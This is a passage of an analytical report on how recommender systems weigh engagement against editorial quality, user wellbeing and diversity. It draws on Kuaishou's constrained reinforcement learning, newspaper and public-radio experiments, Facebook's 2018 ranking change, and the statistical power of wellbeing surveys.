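A policy can meet some limits only by randomising. To average 2.5 sensational videos per session, it would have to show C in half of the sessions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) considers a similar constraint that guarantees every group of items a minimum exposure. When two groups take opposite sides of a topic, choosing between them at random can meet the minimum on average, but a ranking optimised under the constraint can meet it with more relevant items.

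### Kuaishou's floors under likes and shares

Kuaishou has tried constrained reinforcement learning with live users, although its constraints were not editorial. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which maximises watch time while trying to keep interactions such as likes, shares and comments above minimum levels.

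The usual method uses a weighted sum of all the responses as the reward. This works badly when some responses are rare. In a public dataset of 68 million short-video views, 1.6% of views led to a like, 0.24% to a comment and 0.048% to a press of the "hate" button. Every view has a watch time, so the watch-time signal dominates the others. Finding good weights for several constraints at once also takes many slow training runs.

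An actor-critic method pairs a policy, the actor, with a network that estimates future reward, the critic. Cai and colleagues give each kind of response its own critic and train in two stages. They first train a policy to maximise interactions alone. Then they train the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the interaction policy. With one interaction policy, π₂, the best compromise is:

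π(a | s) ∝ π₂(a | s) × e^(A/λ)

A, the advantage of video a, is how much more watch time the video should bring than the main policy's average choice in that state. Suppose the interaction policy would pick a cooking video 80% of the time and a prank video 20% of the time, and the advantage is 0 for the cooking video and 1 for the prank. The compromise then picks the prank 65% of the time with λ at 0.5, 40% with λ at 1, and 22% with λ at 10.

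The team gives every constraint the same fixed λ. Because λ doesn't rise when interactions fall too low, the system isn't guaranteed to meet its minimum levels.

In the live experiment, the team trained the policies for a couple of days, froze them and measured the results within one day, comparing them with those of the platform's existing ranking model.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
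|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interaction policy alone | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage policy | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

Cai and colleagues treat changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions as statistically significant. By that standard, the two-stage policy beat the combined reward on watch time only narrowly, if at all, but it kept most of the extra shares and downloads. Comments fell under all three methods, which they attribute to a trade-off between commenting and watching.

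Tests on the public dataset are more relevant to editorial limits because they include the "hate" button. Compared with a policy that imitated the original recommender, optimizing the combined reward raised estimated watch time by 1.7% but also raised "hate" responses by 28%. The two-stage policy raised watch time by 2.2% and cut "hate" responses by 19%. Another method cut them by 57% but reduced watch time by 7.4%. Evidently, a harm that occurs in about one view in 2,000 can increase without lowering a combined reward much.

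A platform could build an editorial limit in the same way, by training the first policy to choose videos that raters approve of. The Kuaishou experiments did not include such a policy.

### Protecting the most exposed users

A limit on expected exposure protects the average user, but some content does harm mainly in large amounts. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of diet videos, which may be fine one at a time but not as an endless stream for someone with an eating disorder.

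Suppose diet videos make up 2% of recommendations for 95 users out of 100 and 60% for the other five. The average is 4.9%, so the platform meets a limit of 5%. It could lower the average to 3.0% either by removing diet videos from the feeds of the 95 users who hardly see them or by cutting the share for the other five from 60% to 22%. Both changes count equally toward a limit on the average.

Singh, Halpern and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone*, which they presented in 2020 at FAccTRec, a workshop on responsible recommendation. Their method orders users' histories by the share of unhealthy items, calculates the average share within the most exposed group, and penalises the policy for that average. If the group is the most exposed 5%, the objective is roughly:

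expected reward − λ × average exposure among the most exposed 5%

In the example, the second term would use 60% after the first change and 22% after the second, so only the second change would reduce the penalty. Statisticians call this average over the worst cases the conditional value at risk. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023) uses it to improve recommendations for the least satisfied users.

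*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* reports that Singh and colleagues' method reduced the share of unhealthy items both on average and in the worst cases. However, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) found that in a simulated advertising recommender, policies that limited the worst outcomes earned less reward on average, though they did better in their worst cases.

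Exposure can also make a user want more of the same content. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models users whose interests move towards what they consume, and looks for policies that balance clicks against the likelihood of harm over the long run. For such users, a limit based on current interests could later become too loose.

The people most exposed to these items may include some whom the items help. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) warns that recommenders may associate videos that promote eating disorders with videos about recovery. If a quality score made the same mistake, the penalty would fall hardest on people who watch recovery videos every day. The share of unhealthy items is also only a proxy for health. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible* (2025) proposes a constrained Markov decision process that protects users' wellbeing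 directly, but leaves experiments to future work.

### Why short tests mislead

Two companies have kept comparison groups long enough to measure how demotion affects use of their services over time, and at both, the later effect was the opposite of the early one.

YouTube demoted videos its systems judged trashy or tabloid-like. Three weeks later, watch time had fallen by 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group that kept the old ranking. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from Cristos Goodrow, whom John Doerr quotes in a 2017 book.

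Facebook ran the opposite experiment by using fewer quality terms in the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important terms were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to display advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users.

YouTube would have dropped its demotion and Facebook would have dropped its quality terms if they had relied only on early results, which are all that a launch test provides.

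A likely explanation is that people click on clickbait immediately but open an app less often only after many disappointments. In an invented example, clickbait makes each remaining user 0.4% more active but drives away an extra 0.02% of users every week. A two-week test shows a 0.36% gain in total activity. The gain disappears by week 20, and after two years total activity is about 1.7% lower than it would have been without the clickbait.

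Even the long experiments probably missed part of the effect. A company can split its users into groups, but both groups see content from the same creators. If most users stop seeing clickbait, creators have less reason to make it, and the comparison group then sees less of it too. The difference between the groups will therefore understate the effect of demotion on the whole service.

The summary by Cunningham and colleagues gives no margins of error or figure for the two-year decline at Facebook. YouTube's watch time may have recovered because viewers came to trust the recommendations, or because the recommender had time to learn what else they would watch. Both experiments measured how much people used the service, which does not show that they were better off.

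Staff at the workshop behind that paper generally believed that many quality scores raise retention in the long run. Platforms also have ethical reasons to use them, and face pressure to do so from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. They may therefore keep a quality score even if it never brings in enough visits to make up for those it loses.

### Who decides what counts as low quality?

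Few people will defend ad farms, but many other categories are politically contested. Readers accept a newspaper's editorial judgement when they choose that newspaper, but a platform that carries posts from everyone has no agreed standard. YouTube favours news channels and health authorities when people search for news or health. Arcamona and colleagues call this logical but note that news channels sometimes spread misinformation. They doubt that human curators would settle such disputes, because the disagreements are "intensely human and political".

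Classifiers also make mistakes, and the rarer risky items are, the larger the share of flagged items that are harmless. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) cites reviews in which 8% to 10% of recommendations posed a detectable risk to users. Suppose 9% of items are risky, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 items, it would flag 810 risky ones and 455 harmless ones, so 36% of the flagged items would be harmless. If only 1% of items were risky, that share would be 85%. Such high error rates are a good reason to prefer a small penalty to removal when the classifier is unsure.

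Classifier errors may also affect some groups more than others. If a classifier wrongly flags 4% of acceptable posts by one party's supporters and 8% of those by the other's, the platform will demote the second group's acceptable posts at twice the rate, even though no rule mentions a party. Unequal demotion rates alone do not prove such a bias, because one side may have posted more low-quality material. Telling these explanations apart requires people to judge the posts by hand, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* points out that raters often disagree and that both their own views and their instructions can bias the labels.

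A company can depend less on its own standard by looking for approval from people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that drew it from a uniform one. The quality measures included less engagement with bullying and more helpful and respectful language. The method works less well for a minority's concerns, which may matter a great deal to one group but not interest anyone else.

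Users can also set their own limits. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) argues that platforms should let people avoid sensitive content, such as films in which an animal dies, rather than ban it outright. These controls have to work reliably, but the paper cites women with infertility who kept getting fertility advertisements on YouTube after trying to opt out. The controls also help only people who find and use them, which most users never do.

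Meta has moved away from some of its shared standards. In January 2025 it announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, and Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The company also said it was removing most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break the rules, and would require the systems to be more confident before applying the rest. Outsiders can't calculate how heavily X penalises low-quality posts, because its ranking weights are private.

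Facebook's interest model for Reels, by contrast, demotes videos according to each viewer's interests. This avoids imposing one standard on everyone, but it doesn't protect viewers whose interests are themselves harmful.

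## Editorial values in newspaper and public radio recommenders

Newspapers and public broadcasters employ editors to choose stories, but a recommender can use the editors' judgement only if someone turns it into numbers.

### From a value to a formula at Het Financieele Dagblad

*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) describes how Het Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch financial newspaper, chose editorial values for its recommender. After the newspaper took part in an outside study of journalistic values, its developers, data scientists and journalists held their own interviews and meetings to find values that mattered to the newsroom and that the team could put into code. They chose two values, freshness and the ability to surprise readers.

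The team tested only freshness with readers, partly because it considered this feasible and low-risk. It can score freshness one article at a time, whereas other goals, such as variety, require comparing all the candidates, which would slow down the page.

Lu and colleagues measured the freshness of a list by how much of it changes between updates. If two of the five articles are new, the list scores 0.4. To rank single articles, they used the time of publication:

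freshness = 1 − 1 / (1 + log(1 + h))

final score = 0.5 × predicted interest + 0.5 × freshness

Here h is the number of hours between the start of the experiment and the article's publication, and the predicted interest comes from a model trained on clicks.

Because the formula counts days from the start of the experiment, the advantage it gives newer articles fades. Suppose one article has a predicted interest of 0.70 and another, published a day later, has 0.68. If they appear one and two days into the experiment, the newer article scores higher, at 0.738 to 0.731 (using natural logarithms). If they appear nine and ten days in, the older one scores higher, at 0.772 to 0.763.

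The experiment ran for ten days in late 2019 with 1,108 long-standing readers who had volunteered. For one randomly chosen group, freshness made up half of the recommender's score, and the list-freshness measure rose from 0.946 to 0.980. The team also measured accuracy on a scale where 1 means the articles a reader clicked were at the top of the list.

| Part of the website | Accuracy, original ranking | Accuracy, with freshness |
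|---|---|---|
| Today's recommended news | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Articles missed last week | 0.547 | 0.534 |
| Full page of recommendations | 0.498 | 0.474 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Lu and colleagues conclude that adding freshness did not reduce accuracy. However, accuracy on the full page fell by 5%, which could be a real loss that the experiment was too small to confirm. Freshness is also an easy value to add, because people who visit a news site usually want new articles.

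Article quality is harder to reconcile with engagement, since poor articles often attract clicks. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Japan that restricted a news recommender to articles rated as high quality by experts and a set of rules. Clicks and sales rose, so an editorial constraint need not cost a commercial service money.

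### Swedish Radio's scores

Sveriges Radio, the Swedish public broadcaster, asks editors to rate every news story before publication. Zachrison (2020), the broadcaster's head of digital news development, describes the system in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*.

| Rating | What the editor considers |
|---|---|
| Size of the story | Extraordinary, large, standard or light |
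| Public-service values | Rarely covered communities, voices of people affected, reporting on location, strong emotion, compelling audio, ideas from listeners |
| Lifespan | Short for traffic news, long for an investigation, otherwise standard |

The system combines the ratings into a score that starts to fall as soon as the story is published. A major story might start with 25 points and lead the list, then drop below an average but newer story a couple of hours later. If every story lost a hypothetical 4 points an hour, the major story would have 15 points after two and a half hours, and a new story with 16 would replace it at the top.

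In September 2020 the broadcaster's 26 local newsrooms began letting the algorithm order their stories. Local editors rate the stories, partly to prevent a bias towards the big cities. But they rated most of them "standard", so the algorithm had little except age to distinguish them. Platforms have the same problem with surveys in which nearly everyone gives four or five stars.

Zachrison reports that the ratings encouraged reporters to leave the office more often. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an independent ethnography of the broadcaster from 2018 to 2023, also found that reporters spent less time at their desks, and that they used sound creatively to convey a sense of place. It concludes that the rating categories changed the organisation more than the automatic sorting did. The ratings also gave managers data for continuously auditing journalists' work, a use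 that *Managing Public Service* documents too.

The categories can therefore distort the journalism as well as improve it. A reporter who needs credit for being on location might go out to record street noise when the story required a day of reading court documents. Twitter's engagement ranking also promoted strong emotion, which is one of the criteria. Zachrison says the quality of the journalism rose, but this is the broadcaster's own judgement, and the evidence concerns reporters' habits rather than what listeners gained.

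Rating hundreds of stories a day also takes a lot of editors' time. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, has tried using language models instead. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) had several models rate articles for depth, diversity, cross-border relevance and attention to the future, and found promising agreement with experienced editors. According to YepNews, the system now processes every article in a shared news hub, where it helps editors find stories. Agreement with editors is a limited test, because a model that copies their ratings will also copy their blind spots.

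### An editor against an algorithm in Germany

In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) compared the clicks generated by an editor's choice of article with those generated by an algorithm's. They ran the experiment on one of Germany's largest news sites from December 2017 to May 2018. Each time someone opened the home page, the site randomly showed one of two versions. In the first, the editor ordered all the articles. In the second, the editor still chose the top three, but an algorithm picked the fourth from about 80 articles that editors had selected for the page.

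The algorithm combined the reader's past clicks with what other readers were clicking at the time. Across all visits, its choices got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editor's. When the researchers compared visits by the same person, which removes the influence of people who came only once, the algorithm's choices got about 4% more clicks than the editor's.

The result depended on how much data a reader had supplied. The editor did better with readers who had visited up to three times, and the algorithm overtook the editor at about five visits. By 50 visits, the algorithm's choices got 18.5% more clicks, and further visits added little. The algorithm had more trouble with new readers with unusual tastes, because other people's clicks were a poor guide to what they liked.

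The algorithm also needed recent data. For six days in January 2018, a programming error cut it off from new information about individual readers, and clicks on its choices fell 11% below the editor's. The editor also did better when the news was surprising, such as on days when German athletes won Olympic gold medals or the talks on forming a government took an unexpected turn. An algorithm that learns from past clicks has little relevant data for such stories.

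In the published version, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. For example, a site could let the editor choose the articles for new visitors and on days of unexpected news.

The algorithm's objective is to maximize clicks, so judging an editor by clicks favors the algorithm. The site's editors did watch click figures closely, because the site depended on advertising. But an editor might put a report on the federal budget fourth because voters ought to see it. If readers clicked more on the algorithm's football story, the experiment would count the editor's choice only as the worse one.

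### More variety for the newspaper, less for the reader

The German researchers also measured how concentrated each person's reading was by squaring the share of clicks that went to each subject and adding up the squares. Someone who divides their clicks equally between politics and sport scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and someone with an 80–20 split scores 0.68. For clicks on the fourth article, the algorithm raised this measure by 6%, and the effect grew as people made more visits.

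Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper, seems to have reached the opposite result. Its editors place the first four articles on the home page by hand, along with three or four others further down. They also choose which articles the algorithm may use for the remaining places and give each one a news value. The New York Times has a similar override, which Nieman Lab describes as "pinning" a story to the top.

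For 34 days from November 2023, Aftenposten added a personal score to the ranking for half of about 58,000 subscribers:

| Part of the score | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recent clicks by all readers | 50% | 40% |
| Publication time and editors' news value | 25% | 20% |
| Share of readers who clicked when shown the article | 25% | 20% |
| Predicted interest for this reader | – | 20% |

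Holzleitner and colleagues call this "controlled personalization", but clicks determine 80% of the new score. Editors exercise control mainly by choosing the candidates and reserving places, which are hard constraints on the formula.

Subscribers with the personal score saw 11.7% fewer articles as they scrolled and clicked 1.2% more. As a group, they clicked on 229 different articles a day, compared with 128 in the other group. Holzleitner and colleagues take this wider range as a sign that subscribers will become better informed. The newspaper adopted the system.

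The figures don't support that inference, because they combine the reading of thousands of people. Subscribers in both groups clicked on about 12 articles each over the month. Suppose a newspaper has 50 readers who prefer politics and 50 who prefer sport, and each reads five articles on each subject. If personalisation then gives every reader ten articles on their favourite subject, the newspaper's total is still half politics and half sport, but each reader sees only one subject. If the articles within each subject also differ from reader to reader, the readers as a group see a wider range of articles even though each of them sees fewer subjects.

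In an earlier test at Het Financieele Dagblad, the editors' highlighted articles covered 30% of the day's output. One reader's top five recommendations covered only 12%, but those of all 115 readers together covered 77%. Even within a single list, the recommendations came from a wider range of sections than the editors' choices did. Whether the recommender or the editors offered more variety therefore depends on whether one reader's list or all the lists are counted, and on whether variety means more articles or more subjects.

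Aftenposten's analysis also left out the articles that editors had placed by hand, so the published results can't show whether subscribers who scrolled less missed some of the ones further down the page.

### What diversity is for

A narrower selection is a fault only if a news service ought to provide a broad one. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, connect the question to four theories of democracy, which make different demands on the news:

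| Theory | What news should do | Overlap between readers | Tone | Balance of viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Serve each person's own interests | Little needed | No demand | No demand |
| Participatory | Prepare citizens to take part in public life | Large | Moderately emotional | In proportion to how common they are |
| Deliberative | Confront people with opposing arguments | Large | Calm | Equal |
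| Critical | Give marginalised people a voice | Large | Emotional | Rarest views get most space |

The German algorithm gave people more of their favourite subjects, which is acceptable by the liberal standard but not by the participatory standard if readers missed events that everyone should know about. Vrijenhoek and colleagues do not rank the theories. They say that each media company must choose among them.

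A company needs to measure these qualities to check a recommender against the chosen theory. In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) cite staff at the BBC and the German broadcaster ZDF who had found it hard to turn their editorial standards into measures. Their method compares the mix of articles a person is shown with a reference mix, which could be the person's reading history, the articles available or another person's recommendations.

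Articles near the top count for more, because people are more likely to see them. Suppose a list has four articles expressing view A and one expressing view B, and the five places have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. View B makes up 44% of the weighted list if its article comes first and 9% if it comes last.

The method then calculates the distance between the weighted mix, Q, and the reference mix, P:

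distance = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

M is the average of the two mixes, and KL is the divergence also used to measure how far a language model has moved from its reference model. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common.

Suppose view A accounts for 80% of the available articles and 80% of a weighted list. The target under the participatory theory is 80–20, which the list matches exactly, so the distance is 0. Under the deliberative theory the target is 50–50, and the distance is 0.07. The critical theory reverses the proportions to 20–80, and the distance is 0.28.

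The labels used in these calculations are less reliable than the calculations themselves. Opinions in a text are hard for software to recognise, so a company may have to count mentions of political parties instead. Vrijenhoek and colleagues also warn that counting mentions of minority groups gives credit to articles that disparage them. *D-RDW* (2025) set target values for such measures and compared recommenders on past data. Different recommenders did best on different measures. These measures describe what a recommender offers, which readers may ignore.

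### Is this paternalism?

One objection is that adults can decide for themselves what to read. An editor who places a story about pensions above the football report a reader would have clicked seems to overrule that reader for the reader's own good. Vrijenhoek and colleagues themselves call the participatory model more paternalistic than the liberal one, which lets people read mostly celebrity news if they freely choose to.

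Defenders of editorial ranking can reply that every ranking reflects a judgement. A chronological list favours whoever publishes most often. Ranking by clicks assumes that readers prefer whatever they click on impulse. Aftenposten's staff had to decide how much a reader's past clicks should count, and they could not have settled that with data alone.

This reply shows that ranking by clicks isn't neutral, but some judgements still give readers more influence than others. A reader who ignores football will soon see less of it in a feed ranked by clicks, but ignoring a story doesn't change the score an editor gave it.

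A better defence is that some editorial choices are meant to benefit people other than the reader. Promoting election coverage because badly informed votes affect everyone is no more paternalistic than requiring jury service. That defence depends on readers learning something from the coverage, and the Dutch, German and Norwegian experiments did not test what readers knew. They measured clicks and variety, and Aftenposten also measured scrolling and reading time. None measured wellbeing, which could fall if more serious news left readers better informed but more anxious.

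The public can also help set the standard. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) describes how the Dutch public broadcaster NPO asks thousands of people every day about the public value of programmes they have watched, then uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. The standard then depends less on editors, but a majority may see little value in a programme that matters a lot to a small community.

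The objection is weakest when editors fill a few places that everyone can see, such as the top of Aftenposten's home page, because readers know who chose those stories and can scroll past them. It is stronger when an editorial weight is hidden in a personal feed, because readers can't tell whether a story is there because an editor thought it important or because of something they clicked last week.

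## Facebook's 2018 ranking change, and how large an effect on wellbeing could be

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rebuild its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", and gave users' wellbeing as a reason. Later that year it surveyed 100,000 people to see whether their wellbeing had changed, which few companies have done after altering a recommender. The survey found no difference. Whether that result means the new feed had no effect depends on how large an effect was likely and how small an effect the survey could detect.

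### Points for conversation

Facebook gave its reasoning in *Hard Questions* (2017), a post from the month before the announcement. The post argued that people's health and happiness depend heavily on the strength of their relationships. It also said that people tended to feel worse after passively reading the feed, while research had linked exchanging messages and comments with friends to better wellbeing. A feed that started more conversations should therefore be better for users than one that filled their time with videos. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the service as a result of the change.

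Software can't directly measure whether a conversation is meaningful, so Facebook counted interactions and weighted them by type. In 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal described the company's internal points system, using documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied. A like earned 1 point. A reaction, such as "love" or "angry", earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A substantial comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how the people involved knew each other.

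In an invented example, a photo of a new baby gets 60 likes and 4 substantial comments, for 180 points. A post accusing a local school of a cover-up gets 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 12 substantial comments, for 420 points. The second post scores higher even if most of its comments are insults.

According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more outraged and sensational to suit the new system. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, says in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that many publishers told the company its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis from 2020 in which posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, were more likely than average to strike users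 as "bad for the world".

This is good evidence that the points rewarded conflict. It doesn't show how much angrier they made the feed, since outrage attracted comments and shares before 2018 too. Facebook told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. But its researchers had made the narrower criticism that a ranking change can give publishers a reason to inflame existing divisions.

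In 2021 Facebook reversed part of the design when it stopped counting predicted comments and shares, which the points system had favoured, in favour of political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues also ranked political and health posts differently from the rest. Iyer argues that ranking such subjects by engagement turns them into entertainment.

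### What the holdout groups showed

Facebook had kept a holdout group of users on the old ranking. In a 2018 test, the new ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If 30% of users had chosen the top answer under the old ranking, about 30.15% would have chosen it under the new one.

Other survey answers barely changed. According to a 2019 document, the effects on users' satisfaction with the feed, its relevance and whether it showed people who were important to them were either not statistically significant or only barely significant, even with large samples. The last question was the most direct test of the change, which was supposed to bring users closer to the people who matter to them. In a 2020 document, Facebook staff called measures of users' sentiment "often too noisy" to guide everyday product decisions.

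The survey asked 100,000 people about their general wellbeing and found no difference between users of the new ranking and a group that had gone without the changes for six months. The summary by Cunningham and colleagues doesn't give the margin of error or the group sizes, and both are needed to judge how large an effect the result rules out.

### How many answers a wellbeing test needs

Researchers usually want a test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Calculating the required sample size takes two steps.

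With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/n) standard deviations (SD). At the usual 5% threshold, a result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. For 80% of results to pass that mark, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest effect the test can reliably detect is therefore:

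effect = 2.80 × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = 15.7 / effect²

Halving the effect quadruples the number of answers needed. The last column below assumes that 2% of people answer, as with Google's item-level surveys.

| True effect | Answers needed in each group | People to ask in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 78,500 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 314,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,250 | about 2 million |
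| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | about 7.9 million |

If Facebook split its 100,000 respondents equally, it could reliably detect an effect of about 0.018 SD. But companies usually keep holdouts small because they expect their changes to be improvements. With 10,000 people in the holdout and 90,000 in the other group, Facebook could reliably detect only effects of about 0.03 SD or larger. Either way, the survey is strong evidence against an average effect of 0.05 SD and weak evidence against one of 0.01 SD.

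The 0.5% rise in top satisfaction answers was a much smaller effect. If the share rose from 30% to 30.15%, the effect was about 0.003 SD, and a test would need nearly 1.5 million answers in each group to detect it reliably. The survey of 100,000 could not have detected an equally small change in wellbeing.

A platform can survey fewer people if it asks the same people before and after the change. If their two answers have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first answer removes 36% of the variance, and the number of people needed to detect an effect of 0.02 SD falls from 39,250 to about 25,000.

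### Paying people to leave

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of leaving Facebook, a much larger change than a new ranking formula. Their team included Meta employees, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

In September 2020, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the American presidential election, and the others $25 to stay off for just the first week. Both groups knew they were in a study about leaving, and comparing them measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Meta's records show that the control group used the service on about 90% of days in those five weeks, compared with 15% to 20% for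 the six-week group.

After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The estimates are for people who stayed away completely.

| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state overall | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
| Less depression | +0.039 SD | +0.026 SD |
| Less anxiety | +0.028 SD | +0.024 SD |
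| Time on the service | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
| Time on all phone apps | −9 minutes a day | No significant change |

An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52nd. Averaged over both services and all three feelings, the effect equalled about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, according to an analysis of 419 trials that Allcott and colleagues cite, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for the 61 outcomes it tested.

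Seven earlier experiments had asked people to give up social media for at least a week, and their weighted average effect was larger, at 0.11 SD. Most of the experiments were small, and the one with the largest effect, 0.47 SD, had 140 participants. With 70 people in each group and no adjustment for earlier answers, an effect has to reach about 0.33 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is small, a study of this size can find a significant result only by overestimating it.

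The experiment by Allcott and colleagues was about 20 times the size of the largest before it, but its confidence interval for Facebook was still about 0.06 SD wide. This implies that it could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.04 SD or more.

In Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025), a researcher named Ferguson objects that the three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety, and that we can learn little about everyday use from the weeks before a presidential election. Allcott and colleagues did not find significantly larger effects among politically engaged people, which somewhat weakens the second objection. The sample is a greater concern. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 17,802 of those in the main analysis completed the final survey, or about one in 600. All of them had been willing to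 leave Facebook if paid $25 a week, and people who depend on it for company may have refused.

Participants also knew whether they had left, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Ranking experiments are less prone to this problem because users rarely know which formula is ranking their posts.

### Why leaving does not set an upper limit

Correcting Facebook's ranking could improve users' emotional state by more than the 0.060 SD gained from leaving Facebook, because that figure combines the good and bad effects of the service. If, for example, contact with friends on Facebook improved a user's emotional state by 0.10 SD and the ranking worsened it by 0.16 SD, leaving would remove both effects and produce a gain of 0.06 SD, while correcting the ranking could produce a gain of 0.16 SD.

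The comparison also depends on what people do instead. Participants who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of their saved time on other apps. They used TikTok, YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat more. The experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing one engagement-ranked feed largely with other such feeds and other apps, which could be much smaller than the effect of all such feeds together.

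Someone may feel a little happier without Facebook and still value it for invitations and news of relatives. Stanford's *Tuning out* describes an earlier experiment in which the median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. After the break, participants wanted to use Facebook less, but the average user asked for only slightly less money to take another break. Each participant also took the break alone, while their friends kept organising things on Facebook.

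### Chronological feeds

Replacing the ranked feed with a roughly chronological one is a smaller change than leaving the platform but a larger one than most launches. The effect on use can take time to appear. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. The much larger falls in the 2020 experiments were averages over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

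Broader outcomes changed far less. Cunningham and colleagues report that large ranking changes, including the 2020 chronological feeds, typically moved measures such as polarisation and wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD over six weeks. The 2020 experiments were mainly about politics, so they are stronger evidence about political attitudes than about mood. A later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues measured wellbeing and found no significant effect. But even if it had split all 4,965 participants into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.08 SD or more without adjusting for their earlier answers. People gained less than that by leaving Facebook altogether.

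A chronological feed is also a poor test of what a better ranking could achieve, because it removes the quality scores along with the engagement ranking. In 2020, users given a chronological feed spent less time on it, and it contained more untrustworthy sources. These two changes may have had opposite effects on how users felt.

### Small averages and vulnerable users

An average effect close to zero can hide a much larger effect on a few people. Suppose a ranking change lowers wellbeing by 0.20 SD for 5% of users and does nothing to the rest. The average effect is 0.01 SD, and detecting it would take 157,000 answers in each group. If the platform knew in advance who the 5% were, it could survey only them and would need about 390 answers in each group. If the change also raised wellbeing by 0.20 SD for another 5%, the average effect would be zero, and comparing the group averages would not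 reveal either effect, however large the sample.

The deactivation experiment suggests that such differences exist. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for all other groups were less than half as large and not statistically significant. People over 35 seemed to benefit more than younger users from leaving Facebook. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the difference among the four age and gender groups on Instagram was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). The result for young women fits a widespread concern about Instagram, but it needs to be tested in an experiment that specifies the group in advance.

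Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the effects of ranking changes often differed widely between countries, age groups, and frequent and occasional users. Others found that most changes had fairly similar proportional effects on everyone. Even then, an equal percentage change matters more to people who start with more exposure. A 10% cut in posts about extreme dieting removes one post a month for someone who sees ten and thirty for someone who sees three hundred.

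Narrow questions are more sensitive than questions about general wellbeing because fewer things outside the app affect the answers. An internal Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing. One platform, which said that "a narrow scope works", could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found general wellbeing hard to raise. However, narrow questions can miss harm that nobody thought to ask about, such as lost sleep.

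### Creators and friends

The 2018 holdout had another limitation, which more survey answers could not have fixed. Both groups saw posts by the same publishers, as in the company's test with fewer quality terms, so the comparison missed any harm from angrier posts that the new points encouraged publishers to write.

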